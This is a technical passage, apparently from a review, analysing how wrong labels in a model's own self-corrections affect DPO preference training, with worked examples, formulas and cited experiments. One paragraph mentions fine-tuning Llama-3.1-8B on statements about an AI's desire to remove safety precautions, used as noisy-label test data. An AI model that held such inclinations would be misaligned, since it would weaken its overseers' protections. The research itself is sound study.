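$$N_{\text{eff}} = N(1-2\varepsilon)^2$$

clean pairs. This is the effective number of pairs. It also equals the square of the surplus divided by the number of pairs, which makes it easy to calculate. After one round of the example, the surplus is 140 and the effective number is 140²/220, or about 89.

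The effective number is about 122 after two rounds, peaks at about 128 after three, and falls to about 123 after four. The fourth round increases the number of pairs by 28%, so the surplus would have to grow by 13% to keep the effective number from falling, but it grows by only 11%. If the developer continued indefinitely, the surplus would level off while the number of pairs kept growing, and the effective number would fall towards zero.

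Where the peak falls depends heavily on the assumptions. If both rates were twice as high, the limit would still be 75%, but accuracy would approach it so quickly that the effective number would peak at round 1. If both were half as high, the peak would come at round 7. The example is therefore no reason to prefer three rounds in practice.

The measure is also rough because it treats the pairs as independent. When a model changes a wrong answer to a right one and then back to a wrong one, it produces one correct label and one backwards label for the same question. If it returns to its original wrong answer, the second pair reverses the preference in the first. Pairs also differ in how much they change the model in DPO, because the size of the update depends on how strongly the model already favours the chosen answer.

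The fall after round 3 happens only because the developer gives every pair equal weight. Suppose instead that pairs from round $t$ get a weight $w_t$. If the round supplies $n_t$ pairs with a flip rate of $\varepsilon_t$, the squared signal divided by the noise becomes

$$\frac{\left[\sum_t w_t\, n_t (1-2\varepsilon_t)\right]^2}{\sum_t w_t^2\, n_t}.$$

The effective number of pairs is largest when each round's weight is proportional to $1-2\varepsilon_t$, and it then equals $\sum_t n_t(1-2\varepsilon_t)^2$. Each round adds its own effective number to this total, which can't be negative, so another round never lowers the total.

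In the example, pairs from rounds 2, 3 and 4 would get 69%, 45% and 29% of the weight of a first-round pair. As rounds are added, the effective number would rise from 89 to 126, 140 and 146, and eventually level off at about 149. The later rounds do no harm, but they add so little that the computation may be better used on new questions. The developer would also need a training loss that accepts weights, and some questions with known answers to measure each round's flip rate.

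### Pairing the first answer with the last

A developer can avoid the falling label accuracy in this model by pairing only the original draft with the final revision, as Zeng and colleagues did in one version of their method. Each question then gives at most one pair, no matter how many rounds the model runs.

After $t$ rounds, an answer that started wrong is right with probability $a^*\left[1-(1-c-d)^t\right]$, and one that started right is wrong with probability $(1-a^*)\left[1-(1-c-d)^t\right]$. The number of rounds enters both in the same way, so it cancels when one divides the correct labels by the total. What remains is

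$$\frac{(1-a_0)\,c}{(1-a_0)\,c + a_0\,d},$$

which is the label accuracy after a single round.

| Rounds | Correct labels | Backwards labels | Decisive pairs | Label accuracy | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 40 | 220 | 82% | 89 |
| 2 | 288 | 64 | 352 | 82% | 143 |
| 3 | 353 | 78 | 431 | 82% | 175 |
| 4 | 392 | 87 | 479 | 82% | 194 |

With the same answers to the same 1,000 questions, this gives 273 fewer pairs after four rounds than pairing each answer with the next. Yet the surplus of correct over backwards labels is 305 either way. The missing pairs consist of equal numbers of correct and backwards labels, from questions on which the model changed its mind more than once. Leaving them out removes noise without removing any of the surplus. (A filter that requires successive revisions to agree would also drop many of these questions.)

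In this model, extra rounds can reduce the label accuracy of first-and-last pairs only if later revisions are worse than early ones. Suppose the second round fixed 10% of wrong answers and spoiled 20% of right ones. First-and-last pairing would then give 186 correct labels and 108 backwards ones, and label accuracy would fall from 82% to 63%. The advantage of first-and-last pairing therefore depends on the assumption that $c$ and $d$ stay the same.

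Constant rates don't guarantee good labels either. If most labels are backwards in the first round, then under the formula most will also be backwards in every later round, and the number of backwards labels will grow.

### Do the rates stay the same?

The best support for constant rates comes from Yang and colleagues, who tested eight models and eight datasets, though not every combination, over five correction rounds. They estimated $c$ and $d$ from a single round and used them to calculate the whole accuracy curve, which was close to the measured one. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, the rates were nearly constant across rounds, and accuracy approached the same limit whatever starting accuracy the researchers set, from 0% to 100%.

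However, Yang and colleagues' procedure made the two-state model more likely to fit. In each round they gave the language model only its latest answer, so its behaviour on a given question couldn't depend on how it had reached that answer. It could if a developer kept the whole conversation in the prompt. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that real self-correction can be much more complex than their theory.

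A change in the limit that accuracy approaches over repeated rounds may explain why self-correction fails. With the prompt "Are you sure?", Llama3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell toward a limit below its starting point. *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, is among the papers that found this prompt makes models abandon right answers.

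In their study of questions about pictures, He and colleagues measured accuracy over three rounds with one of the models, MiniCPM-Llama3-V2.5. The results are much less regular.

| Benchmark | Questions | Draft | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealWorldQA | 765 | 61.7% | 48.5% | 39.2% | 42.6% |
| MMBench | 500 | 79.0% | 76.4% | 75.6% | 72.6% |
| SEEDBench | 500 | 66.8% | 69.8% | 63.8% | 64.0% |

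On RealWorldQA, the model spoiled 101 more answers than it fixed in the first round and 71 more in the second, then fixed 26 more than it spoiled in the third. If the rates of spoiling and fixing were constant, accuracy would either keep moving in one direction or change direction every round, so it couldn't fall twice and then rise. If the decline had continued to slow at the same rate, the model would have spoiled about 50 more answers than it fixed in the third round. Chance could explain part of the gap between that projection and the actual result, but probably not all of it.

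The MMBench figures could reflect a steady decline with some random variation. On SEEDBench, the number of correct answers rose by 15 in the first round and fell by 30 in the second. He and colleagues used a different follow-up prompt there, the only one of the four they tried that raised accuracy. Since they compared the prompts on the same questions, some of the initial gain may have been luck.

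On SEEDBench, first-and-last pairing would have labelled more than half of the decisive pairs correctly after one round. After three rounds, the final answers were less accurate than the drafts, so most of the labels would have been backwards. On the other two benchmarks, most labels would have been backwards from the first round onwards.

Even so, He et al. think extra rounds may help training, because each attempt can produce a different mistake on the same question. This is more plausible for developers who have an answer key.

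### Earlier results on repeated correction

Huang and colleagues' 2023 tests included a second round, and accuracy after two rounds never exceeded that of the drafts. Some models declined in both rounds. On grade-school mathematics, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 43.5% and then 36.5%, while GPT-4's fell from 95.5% to 91.5% and then 89.0%. Others partly recovered, such as GPT-4 Turbo, which fell from 91.5% to 88.0% and then rose to 90.0%, although with only 200 questions a change of that size could easily be chance.

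GPT-3.5's accuracy on the commonsense test also fell sharply and then recovered slightly, going from 75.8% to 38.1% to 41.8%. Constant rates can produce this pattern if $c+d$ is greater than one. GPT-3.5 is then more likely to give a right answer after a wrong one than after a right one, because it tends to abandon its previous answer. Rates of about 0.46 for $c$ and 0.64 for $d$ reproduce all three figures. Two free rates can often match two changes in accuracy, so this match doesn't test the two-state model, but it fits Huang and colleagues' suspicion that their prompt pushed GPT-3.5 towards a different option.

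With these rates, the position rule would label 18% of decisive pairs correctly in the first round and 53% in the second. The share rises only because the first round left so many wrong answers to fix. A developer who saw accuracy rise between the two rounds could mistake this for reliable correction, although the final answers were still far worse than the drafts.

Accuracy figures also give little information about how many pairs a round produces. On 200 mathematics problems, GPT-4's right answers fell from 191 to 183. Reitich (2026) notes in *Correction and Corruption* that the model could have spoiled eight right answers and fixed none of its errors, or spoiled 17 and fixed all nine. The position rule's label accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 35%. To narrow this range, a developer has to record what happened to each answer.

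### Projecting beyond one round

Zhang recorded how the share of correct labels changed over a single round. The last two columns of the table below are projections calculated from Zhang's counts, assuming the rates stay constant.

| Model and task | Draft accuracy | After one revision | Label accuracy, round 1 | Projected label accuracy of new pairs, round 2 | Projected limit on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
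| Llama-3.1-8B, grade-school mathematics | 17% | 43% | 90% | 71% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, grade-school mathematics | 80% | 86% | 75% | 65% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, causal inference | 67% | 78% | 86% | 77% | 92% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, causal inference | 64% | 71% | 81% | 76% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, yes/no reading questions | 89% | 88% | 43% | 46% | 87% |

Llama-3.1-8B has the highest share of correct labels in the first round, but that share falls 19 points in the second because the model's answer accuracy rises quickly and it often changes right answers to wrong ones. The share falls less for the two models tested on causal inference. Llama-3.1-70B's answer accuracy starts above its limit, so its share of correct labels starts below 50% and rises toward it.

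These projections are probably optimistic for most of the models, because questions differ in difficulty. A model tends to fix its easy errors first, so the remaining errors are harder and $c$ falls. However, the right answers that survive a round may be the ones the model is surest of, which would lower $d$ and have the opposite effect.

The share of correct labels could fall faster if there are some questions the model can never answer correctly. Suppose that 300 of the 600 wrong drafts in the worked example are on such questions, and that the model fixes 60% of wrong answers on the other questions and still spoils 10% of right answers. The first round is unchanged, with 180 fixes and 40 spoiled answers. The second round gives 150 decisive pairs, of which 64% have correct labels, compared with 192 pairs and 72% in the original example. The third round gives 129 pairs, of which 55% have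 correct labels.

The effective number of pairs is now about 89 after one round, 90 after two and 76 after three. A developer who looked only at the first round couldn't distinguish this case from the original, where a third round still helped. With first-and-last pairing, label accuracy would again stay at 82%, because the unfixable questions never produce a decisive pair, but the yield would level off much sooner.

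Reitich found differences of this kind in a chain of two operations. Mistral solved 600 synthetic mathematics problems, then solved them again after seeing solutions by Llama 3.2. Qwen 2.5 then checked the results and replaced any answer it judged wrong. If the result of each step depended only on whether the current answer was correct, multiplying the rates for the two steps would give the rates for the whole chain. The multiplied rates were fairly accurate on average, but individual probabilities were off by up to 13 percentage points in some groups of problems.

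Using the same rates for every kind of problem caused larger errors. Reitich estimated the rates on two sets of problems and predicted the final accuracy on a third. The prediction was wrong by 12 points for systems of equations and by 11 points for the most deeply nested arithmetic. Separate rates for each group cut these errors to 2 and 6 points. The chain used three different models, so the results aren't direct evidence about one model that keeps revising, but mixed difficulty should cause a similar problem there.

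The steps inside a revision give another reason to expect $c$ to fall. Li separates correction into detecting that an answer contains an error, finding the error, and fixing it. A model that overlooks an error in one round may well overlook it again in the next, since neither the question nor the model has changed. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) models the chance that an answer is right after a revision as depending on whether it was right before and whether it passed the model's own check. If the model leaves every passing answer unchanged, $c$ can't exceed the share of wrong answers that the check catches. A check that passes 70% of wrong answers would then hold $c$ at 0.3 or below, however good the model is at fixing the errors it notices.

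### More recent models

Results for newer models are mixed. Stav and colleagues found that a single revision improved accuracy on every benchmark they tested when results were pooled across models, which means the models as a group were still below their limits. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 improved consistently through repeated refinement, but the gains shrank in longer chains. The two-state model predicts the same pattern for a model that starts below its limit.

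Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (2026), used the same two rates to study seven models on mathematics and commonsense questions. Only models that changed fewer than about 0.5% of their correct answers to wrong ones avoided losing accuracy. Accuracy rose by 3.4 points for o3-mini and 0.6 points for Claude Opus 4.6, and didn't change for o4-mini. GPT-5 was among the models that lost accuracy.

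Liu and Meng also prevented much of the damage with a prompt. When they told GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer before revising, the share of right answers it changed to wrong ones fell from 2% to zero, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. If $d$ were zero, every decisive pair would have a correct label in every round. But the tiny gain suggests that the model also corrected very few wrong answers, so there would be few such pairs. Liu and Meng think that raising $c$ probably requires training.

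The reasoning model that Ding and colleagues prompted with "Wait" is an extreme case because it rarely changed its answers. If it kept changing them at the rate seen in one round, 1,000 questions would give only about 20 decisive pairs after four rounds, compared with 752 in the worked example. Label accuracy would hardly change from round to round because the accuracy of the model's answers would hardly change.

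## What wrong labels do in direct preference optimisation

Calculating the effective number of pairs assumes that a backwards pair moves the model as far as a correct one, but in the opposite direction. In DPO this is true at the start of training, but as the model learns to favour the better answers, backwards pairs come to have a larger effect than correct ones.

### How DPO weights each pair

Training changes the model's parameters, $\theta$, in small steps that lower the loss, and the gradient gives the direction of each step. For a single pair with DPO margin $m$, the loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, and its derivative with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model is frozen, so the margin changes only through the two probabilities that the policy gives. The chain rule then yields

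$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

A training step moves against this gradient, so the term in brackets makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, while $\sigma(-m)$ weights the pair's contribution to the step. This weight is 0.5 for every pair at the start, when all margins are zero. It falls towards 0 as the model comes to favour the chosen answer and rises towards 1 if the model favours the rejected one.

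This weighting makes sense when the labels are correct, because the model learns most from the pairs it still gets wrong. But a backwards label makes a pair the model gets right look like one it gets wrong. Suppose the model has learned to favour the truly better answer by a margin of 2. If the label is correct, $m$ is 2 and the pair's weight is $\sigma(-2)$, or 0.12. If the label is backwards, $m$ is −2 and the weight is 0.88, more than seven times as large.

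| Margin in favour of the better answer | Weight if the label is correct | Weight if it is backwards | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 20 |

(The weight is only part of a pair's effect, since the bracket also differs from pair to pair. Long answers, for example, contain more words whose probabilities can change.)

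### A cap on the margin

Now suppose that 20% of the decisive pairs are backwards and that the model can't tell which ones, so it favours the better answer by the same margin $u$ in all of them. The correct pairs push $u$ up and the backwards pairs push it down. The average net push per pair is

$$0.8\,\sigma(-u) - 0.2\,\sigma(u) = 0.8 - \sigma(u).$$

This is zero when $\sigma(u)$ is 0.8, which happens at $u = \log(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.39. Beyond that point the backwards pairs outweigh the correct ones and pull the margin down again, although there are only a quarter as many of them. For a flip rate of $\varepsilon$, the balance lies at

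$$u^* = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

With perfect labels there is no balance point, and the margin keeps growing, ever more slowly, for as long as training continues.

A margin is easier to interpret as a change in relative probability. Dividing the margin by $\beta$ and exponentiating the result gives the factor by which the ratio of the better answer's probability to the worse answer's can grow from its value under the reference model.

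| Flip rate | Cap on the margin | Largest change in the ratio, β = 0.1 | Largest change in the ratio, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | about 3.5 billion times | 81 times |
| 20% | 1.39 | about 1 million times | 16 times |
| 30% | 0.85 | about 4,800 times | 5.4 times |
| 40% | 0.41 | 58 times | 2.3 times |
| 50% | 0 | none | none |

At a β of 0.1, the cap will rarely stop the model from changing its answer, but at 0.5 it might. If the reference model is 50 times as likely to give a certain wrong answer as the right one, a 16-fold change still leaves the wrong answer about three times as likely as the right one. With a flip rate of 10%, the same training could make the right answer more likely than the wrong one.

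When more than 50% of the labels are flipped, the cap is negative and DPO trains the model to favour worse answers. The position rule would have given InternLM-XComposer-2-7B a label accuracy of 11% on ScienceQA, which puts the cap at about −2.1.

The formula doesn't include the number of pairs, so doubling the dataset at the same flip rate doesn't change the cap, though it may help a developer reach it more reliably.

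### Memorising individual labels

The cap depends on the model treating all pairs alike. A large model can learn many pairs separately, because it has enough parameters and each pair has its own question and wording.

The weights make this more likely once the margin nears its cap. At a flip rate of 20%, each correct pair then has a weight of 0.2 and each backwards pair a weight of 0.8. In a set of 100 pairs, the 80 correct ones and the 20 backwards ones each have a total weight of 16, so the backwards pairs supply half of the push. The parts of these pushes that all pairs share cancel out, leaving the parts specific to each question. The model can then lower its training loss mainly by learning exceptions, such as that "sphere" is the favoured answer to one question about shapes. As it does, its margin on correct pairs can rise past 1.39 while its margin on backwards pairs falls below zero.

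*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about reward models. It splits the expected training loss into two parts, one measuring fit to true preferences and the other fit to wrong labels, each weighted by how often those labels occur. A model that minimises the total has to fit some of the wrong labels too, and where errors are frequent, the wrong labels dominate the total. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) show in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* that the DPO loss splits in the same way, so the argument should apply to DPO too.

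The longer a model trains on the same preference pairs, the more of them it can memorise. Many developers stop after one or two passes through the data, which prevents some of the harm from isolated wrong labels. Stopping early does not protect against errors that follow a pattern, because the model can learn the pattern without memorising any pairs.

### Random flips, ties and systematic errors

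*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) analyses a simplified model in which each pair is a list of features and the true preference is a direction in feature space. If the features are spread symmetrically, random label flips, which are unrelated to the pair's content, shrink the preference DPO learns but don't change its direction. Flips that depend on the features can change the direction, even when most labels are correct.

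In simulations by Luo and colleagues, the angle between the learned and the true direction averaged 0.15 with correct labels. With 10% to 40% of labels flipped at random, it averaged 0.38, because random flips weaken the signal and make it harder to estimate from a limited number of pairs. The angle grew to 0.59 when the flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference.

A tie has no correct label to reverse. If a developer labels ties by tossing a coin, the average push is $0.5 - \sigma(u)$, which moves the margin towards zero. This wastes computation and adds noise, but it doesn't favour any kind of answer.

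Ties do more harm under the position rule, because it always chooses the revision. The model then learns whatever revisions tend to have in common, which might be extra length or an opening phrase about having checked again. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the first round produced 140 more correct labels than backwards ones, and up to 780 ties. All pairs have the same weight at the start of training, so the model could easily learn more about the common features of revisions than about correctness.

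In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) replaced up to 30% of the pairs in a public dataset with ties, meaning pairs whose two answers had equal scores. They compared DPO with their own method, which tries to recognise ties and avoid learning a preference from them. Their method's lead over DPO grew from 8.3 points with no added ties to 18.5 points with 30%. Both models in each comparison had trained on the same ties, so the result shows that the ties harmed DPO more than the other method, but not how much DPO's own performance fell.

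Systematic errors recur whenever a pair has a certain property. For example, Pan and colleagues note that language models acting as judges often favour long answers that are factually wrong. Length is a property of every pair, so its effects on training add up over the whole dataset, whereas what makes an answer right differs from question to question. A model trained with DPO can therefore learn to write longer answers faster than it learns to write correct ones.

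Another example is a model that repeatedly treats a 20% price rise followed by a 20% cut as restoring the original price. If 10% of its decisive pairs depend on this point, and 90% of those are backwards compared with 5% of the other pairs, the overall flip rate is 13.5%. If the same errors were spread at random, the model would favour the better answer everywhere, with its margin capped at about 1.86. But a model can learn a separate margin for questions about successive percentages. Its margin on the other questions can then rise to 2.94, while its margin on these settles at −2.20, firmly favouring the wrong answer.

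Self-generated labels are prone to errors of this kind because the same parameters produce the answer, the revision and often the verdict. The repeated misreadings and Zhou's lenient judge, described earlier, are examples. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) also expect the errors of language models and hurried people to be systematic, because they come from reasoning failures and social biases.

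Averaging removes only random errors. With 100 pairs and a random flip rate of 20%, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by 60 on average, and this surplus typically varies by about 8. With 10,000 pairs the surplus is 6,000 and varies by about 80, so the right direction is much clearer. On the questions about successive percentages, the surplus is of backwards labels, and it grows from 80 with 100 pairs to 8,000 with 10,000, so more data from the same source only makes the wrong direction clearer.

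Kim, Verma and colleagues argue more generally that extra data reduces uncertainty about questions and answers but does little to reduce noise in the preferences, whether people or models provide the labels. Labels from a source with different weaknesses, such as an answer key for even part of the data, should help more than further labels from the same model.

### A guarantee for random flips

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove that preference training can withstand a high rate of randomly flipped preference labels under four main assumptions. Their theorem covers DPO and several related losses.

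- The questions fall into two groups, and each group has a single preferred answer one token long. The preferred answer might be "yes" throughout one group and "no" throughout the other.
- The model represents each question as a point on a high-dimensional sphere. The points of each group cluster around that group's own direction, and the two directions are far enough apart.
- Each label flips independently, with the same probability $\varepsilon$.
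- Training stops early, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value.

Let $N$ be the number of pairs, $d$ the number of dimensions and $\gamma$ a measure of how tightly the groups cluster. The theorem applies as long as

$$\varepsilon \le \frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right).$$

The trained model then has, with high probability, a low error rate on new pairs from the same source. An error here means that the model's margin doesn't favour the better answer, and the share of errors is at most

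$$c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right)$$

for some constant $c$.

So with enough well-clustered data, the tolerable flip rate approaches 50%. Because the $O$ hides a constant, the first formula can't give a percentage for a particular dataset, but it shows what tolerance depends on. Going from 1,000 pairs to 10,000 cuts the required distance from 50% by a factor of about 2.7. Loose clusters quickly cancel this gain. With 512 dimensions, the exponent in the second formula is about −102 when $\gamma$ is 2, so errors practically vanish. When $\gamma$ is 1/8, the exponent is only about −0.75 and the bound is almost uninformative.

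Im and Li also find that for poorly separated data, the number of pairs needed grows at least roughly in proportion to $1/\big(\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2\big)$. The factor $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ also appears in the effective number of pairs. Raising the flip rate $\varepsilon$ from 20% to 40% would require about nine times as much data.

They tested these predictions by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of statements about an AI system's inclinations, with 0% to 50% of the labels flipped. The first set concerned a desire to remove safety precautions, and the second a willingness to make "acausal trades", or bargains with parties one can't communicate with. The model's internal representations separated the two sides of the second set much more clearly. Accuracy on that set began to fall only at a higher flip rate, while accuracy on the first set soon declined almost linearly.

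Models trained on the same data also differed in how much noise they tolerated. An instruction-tuned version of the 8-billion-parameter model separated the groups best and tolerated the most noise, and a 3-billion-parameter model did worst on both. A developer could therefore measure the separation before training to get some idea of how much a given flip rate will matter.

Self-generated pairs violate several of the theorem's assumptions. Their answers are usually long, and many of the pairs are ties. The theorem also assumes a fixed dataset, so it doesn't cover repeated retraining. And because it covers only the early part of training, it doesn't rule out memorisation later.

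The theorem's most important assumption is that labels flip independently and at a single rate. Im and Li expect the theorem to hold with the average rate when some pairs are more likely to flip than others. That seems safe only if the differences are unrelated to the questions' subject matter. In the example of successive percentages, 13.5% of labels were wrong on average, but nine in ten were wrong in one group of questions.

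### Experiments with flipped labels

Researchers can measure the effect of random flips by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in some pairs of an existing dataset and training on the result. Luo and colleagues did this with 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of instructions with answers rated by a language model. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for two passes at each flip rate and repeated every run three times. A reward model then compared the trained models' answers with those of DPO models trained on the unflipped labels to give a win rate. *TUR-DPO* (2026) reports a similar test on grade-school mathematics, also scored by win rate.

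| Added flips | DPO's win rate against DPO on unflipped labels, from Luo and colleagues | DPO's win rate on grade-school mathematics, from *TUR-DPO* |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 58.7% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 56.2% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 47.6% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 42.1% |

In both tests, DPO still worked fairly well with 10% of labels flipped. On the mathematics problems, it kept 96% of its original win rate with 10% flipped, but only 81% with 20% and 72% with 30%. Its confidence also matched its accuracy less closely, as the average gap between the two (the expected calibration error) grew from 0.101 to 0.162.

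Small differences in such tests can be due to chance. Cho and colleagues retrained DPO on unchanged labels with three random seeds and compared each resulting model with one fixed DPO model on UltraFeedback questions. The retrained models' win rate averaged 46.9%, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points. Luo and colleagues' repeated runs varied less, by about one point with either 0% or 10% wrong labels, so the four-point drop between those two rates is probably real.

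Training seems to have improved the model even when 30% of the labels were flipped. Luo and colleagues' model won 34.5% of comparisons with a DPO model after training on these labels. In Cho and colleagues' tests, the same starting model won only 21.6% of comparisons with a DPO model before any preference training. The two DPO opponents differed in how long they had trained, so this comparison is approximate, but it fits the prediction that random flips below 50% weaken the training signal without reversing it.

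The effective number of pairs suggests a larger loss, since by that measure 19,852 pairs with 30% of labels flipped are equivalent to only about 3,200 clean ones. But the model may have needed far fewer than 19,852 pairs to learn most of what it could from this dataset. In that case, losing five-sixths of the effective pairs would remove much less than five-sixths of the benefit.

All of these experiments flip labels at random, which makes them a best case for self-generated data. A 20% flip rate in a model's own corrections could do more damage than the 20% row of the table shows.

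### How noisy public datasets are

The unflipped labels in these experiments already contained errors. Pan and colleagues estimated the noise in five public datasets with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that are probably wrong.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Share of samples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and a language model | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | people | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | language model | 6.1% |
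| HH-RLHF | people | 39.0% |
| SHP | people | 47.8% |

Such estimates depend heavily on the method. Cho and colleagues found that a separate reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the UltraFeedback labels they checked, nearly four times the share that Cleanlab flagged. For HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness, Im and Li cite an estimate of 25% to 30%, well below Cleanlab's 39%. Some of the disagreement must come from close calls and differences of taste, which no method can clearly judge right or wrong. If 47.8% of SHP's labels had been flipped at random, the cap on the margin would be 0.09 and DPO could learn almost nothing from the dataset.

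The share of wrong labels in the flip experiments was therefore higher than the nominal flip rate. If 6.1% of the original labels were wrong, flipping 30% at random would bring the total to about 32%. If 22.9% were wrong, the total would be about 39%.

The position rule's flip rate varied even more widely in the cases worked out earlier, from zero to 89%. Human labels are therefore not always safer, but a model's own revisions are harder to predict.

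### When DPO fails and relabelling works

Ye and colleagues studied errors that come from a model's limited ability, a case closer to self-generated data. They had small models supervise larger ones on mathematics, database queries and instruction following to see what happens when a supervisor is too weak for the task.

In the mathematics experiment, a 2-billion-parameter model learned from correct solutions to half of the training problems. It then wrote solutions to the other half, many of them wrong, and a 7-billion-parameter model learned to imitate these through supervised fine-tuning, the usual stage before DPO. The larger model became more accurate than its teacher, although it also learned some of the teacher's mistakes.

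DPO was supposed to correct those mistakes. In each retraining cycle, the larger model wrote six solutions to every problem, and the researchers grouped these solutions into three pairs. A classifier built from the small model chose the better solution in each pair. The researchers trained on only the 15% of choices in which the classifier was most confident, because one cycle of training on all the choices gave 32% accuracy, compared with 36% for the confident ones.

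Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the same kind of comparison to repair the fine-tuning data instead. It works as follows.

1. Split the fine-tuning data into two halves and train a separate model on each.
2. Have each model write new solutions for the half it hasn't seen, so that it can't simply repeat solutions it has memorised.
3. Ask the classifier to compare each new solution with the existing one.
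4. Replace the existing solution where the classifier prefers the new one, up to 15% of the dataset per cycle, starting with the choices it is most confident about.
5. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the repaired data.

| Accuracy on grade-school mathematics | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 | Cycle 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

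DPO lost accuracy in every cycle after the first, while refinement gained about two points before falling slightly at the end. The pattern was similar in the other three settings, two of which used a 70-billion-parameter model. DPO brought little or no improvement over supervised fine-tuning, and refinement consistently did better. Three modified versions of the DPO loss, which other researchers had proposed partly to cope with noise, didn't solve the problem either and finished between 33.9% and 35.3%.

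DPO worked when the comparisons were good. It improved the same 7-billion-parameter model when an answer key replaced the classifier, even though the model had learned from faulty solutions.

Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to a trade-off in choosing β. With perfect comparisons, a small β worked best because it let the model change a lot. With the classifier's comparisons, a small β led the model to fit the classifier's mistakes, and only a narrow range of larger values brought any gain. But a large β also kept the model close to its starting point, where it was still imitating its teacher's errors. The margin cap helps to explain why raising β limits both the damage from wrong labels and the benefit from correct ones. A margin of 1.39 allows a million-fold change in relative probability when β is 0.1, but only a 1.6-fold change when β is 3.

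Refinement avoids the dilemma because each cycle starts again from the original model. A wrong comparison adds one bad solution to the dataset, or leaves one there, but its effect on an earlier model's parameters doesn't carry over. The dataset should improve as long as the classifier is right more than half the time. The comparisons are still essential, because performance fell on every task when solutions were replaced without using the classifier.

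Ye and colleagues repeated the test with people working under time pressure. Online workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers to everyday instructions, and 30 to 60 seconds for each comparison. Over two cycles with a 70-billion-parameter model, refinement again did better than DPO. DPO did improve the model this time, but with a small β the improvement was quick at first and then almost stopped. They think the workers' comparisons were fairly reliable even at that pace, which would make this a milder test than the one with the small classifier.

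The study doesn't isolate the effect of systematic errors, because the larger model had learned from faulty solutions as well as faulty comparisons. The larger model's supervisor was also a separate, weaker model. The effect could be worse with self-generated pairs, since the labels would tend to be wrong on the questions where the model most needs correction.

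## Experiments that trade fewer pairs for cleaner ones

Ye and colleagues' model did better when they trained it only on the comparisons their classifier was most confident about. A developer can filter self-generated pairs the same way, discarding those with doubtful labels. This helps if the filter removes enough wrong labels to make up for the good pairs it discards. Prasad and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that measure both effects.

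### A threshold on votes

Their method, Self-Consistency Preference Optimization, labels pairs by the vote among sampled answers described earlier. If the model makes $k$ attempts at a problem, the number of votes for an attempt $y$ is

$$V(y) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{result}(y_j) = \text{result}(y)\big].$$

A pair enters the training set only if its chosen answer $y_w$ has $V(y_w) \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is a threshold that the developer sets.

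Suppose five of eight attempts end in 12, two in 15 and one in 9. The method picks one of the five at random as the chosen answer and uses the attempt that ended in 9 as the rejected one. A threshold of four votes would keep this pair, but six would drop it.

The attempts are parallel samples, not successive corrections, for which the same threshold might work much less well.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, Prasad and colleagues tested thresholds of 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of the eight attempts, which means at least one, three, four and six votes. They trained Llama-3 8B for one retraining cycle on each resulting dataset, using the answer key only to measure the accuracy margin. They didn't calculate the surplus or the last column, which follow from their rounded figures.

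| Votes required | Pairs | Accuracy margin | Test accuracy | Surplus of correct over backwards labels | Pairs × margin² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| untrained model | none | none | 14.46% | none | none |
| 1 | 6,700 | 18% | 15.44% | about 1,210 | 217 |
| 3 | 2,400 | 44% | 16.34% | about 1,060 | 465 |
| 4 | 1,800 | 57% | 17.36% | about 1,030 | 585 |
| 6 | 700 | 68% | 14.76% | about 480 | 324 |

The surplus helps explain why accuracy rose and then fell. Raising the requirement from one vote to four shrank the dataset by 4,900 pairs but the surplus by only about 180. Most of the removed pairs must have been ties or a nearly equal mix of correct and backwards labels. Raising it from four votes to six removed another 1,100 pairs and more than half of the remaining surplus, so this step mostly threw away useful data.

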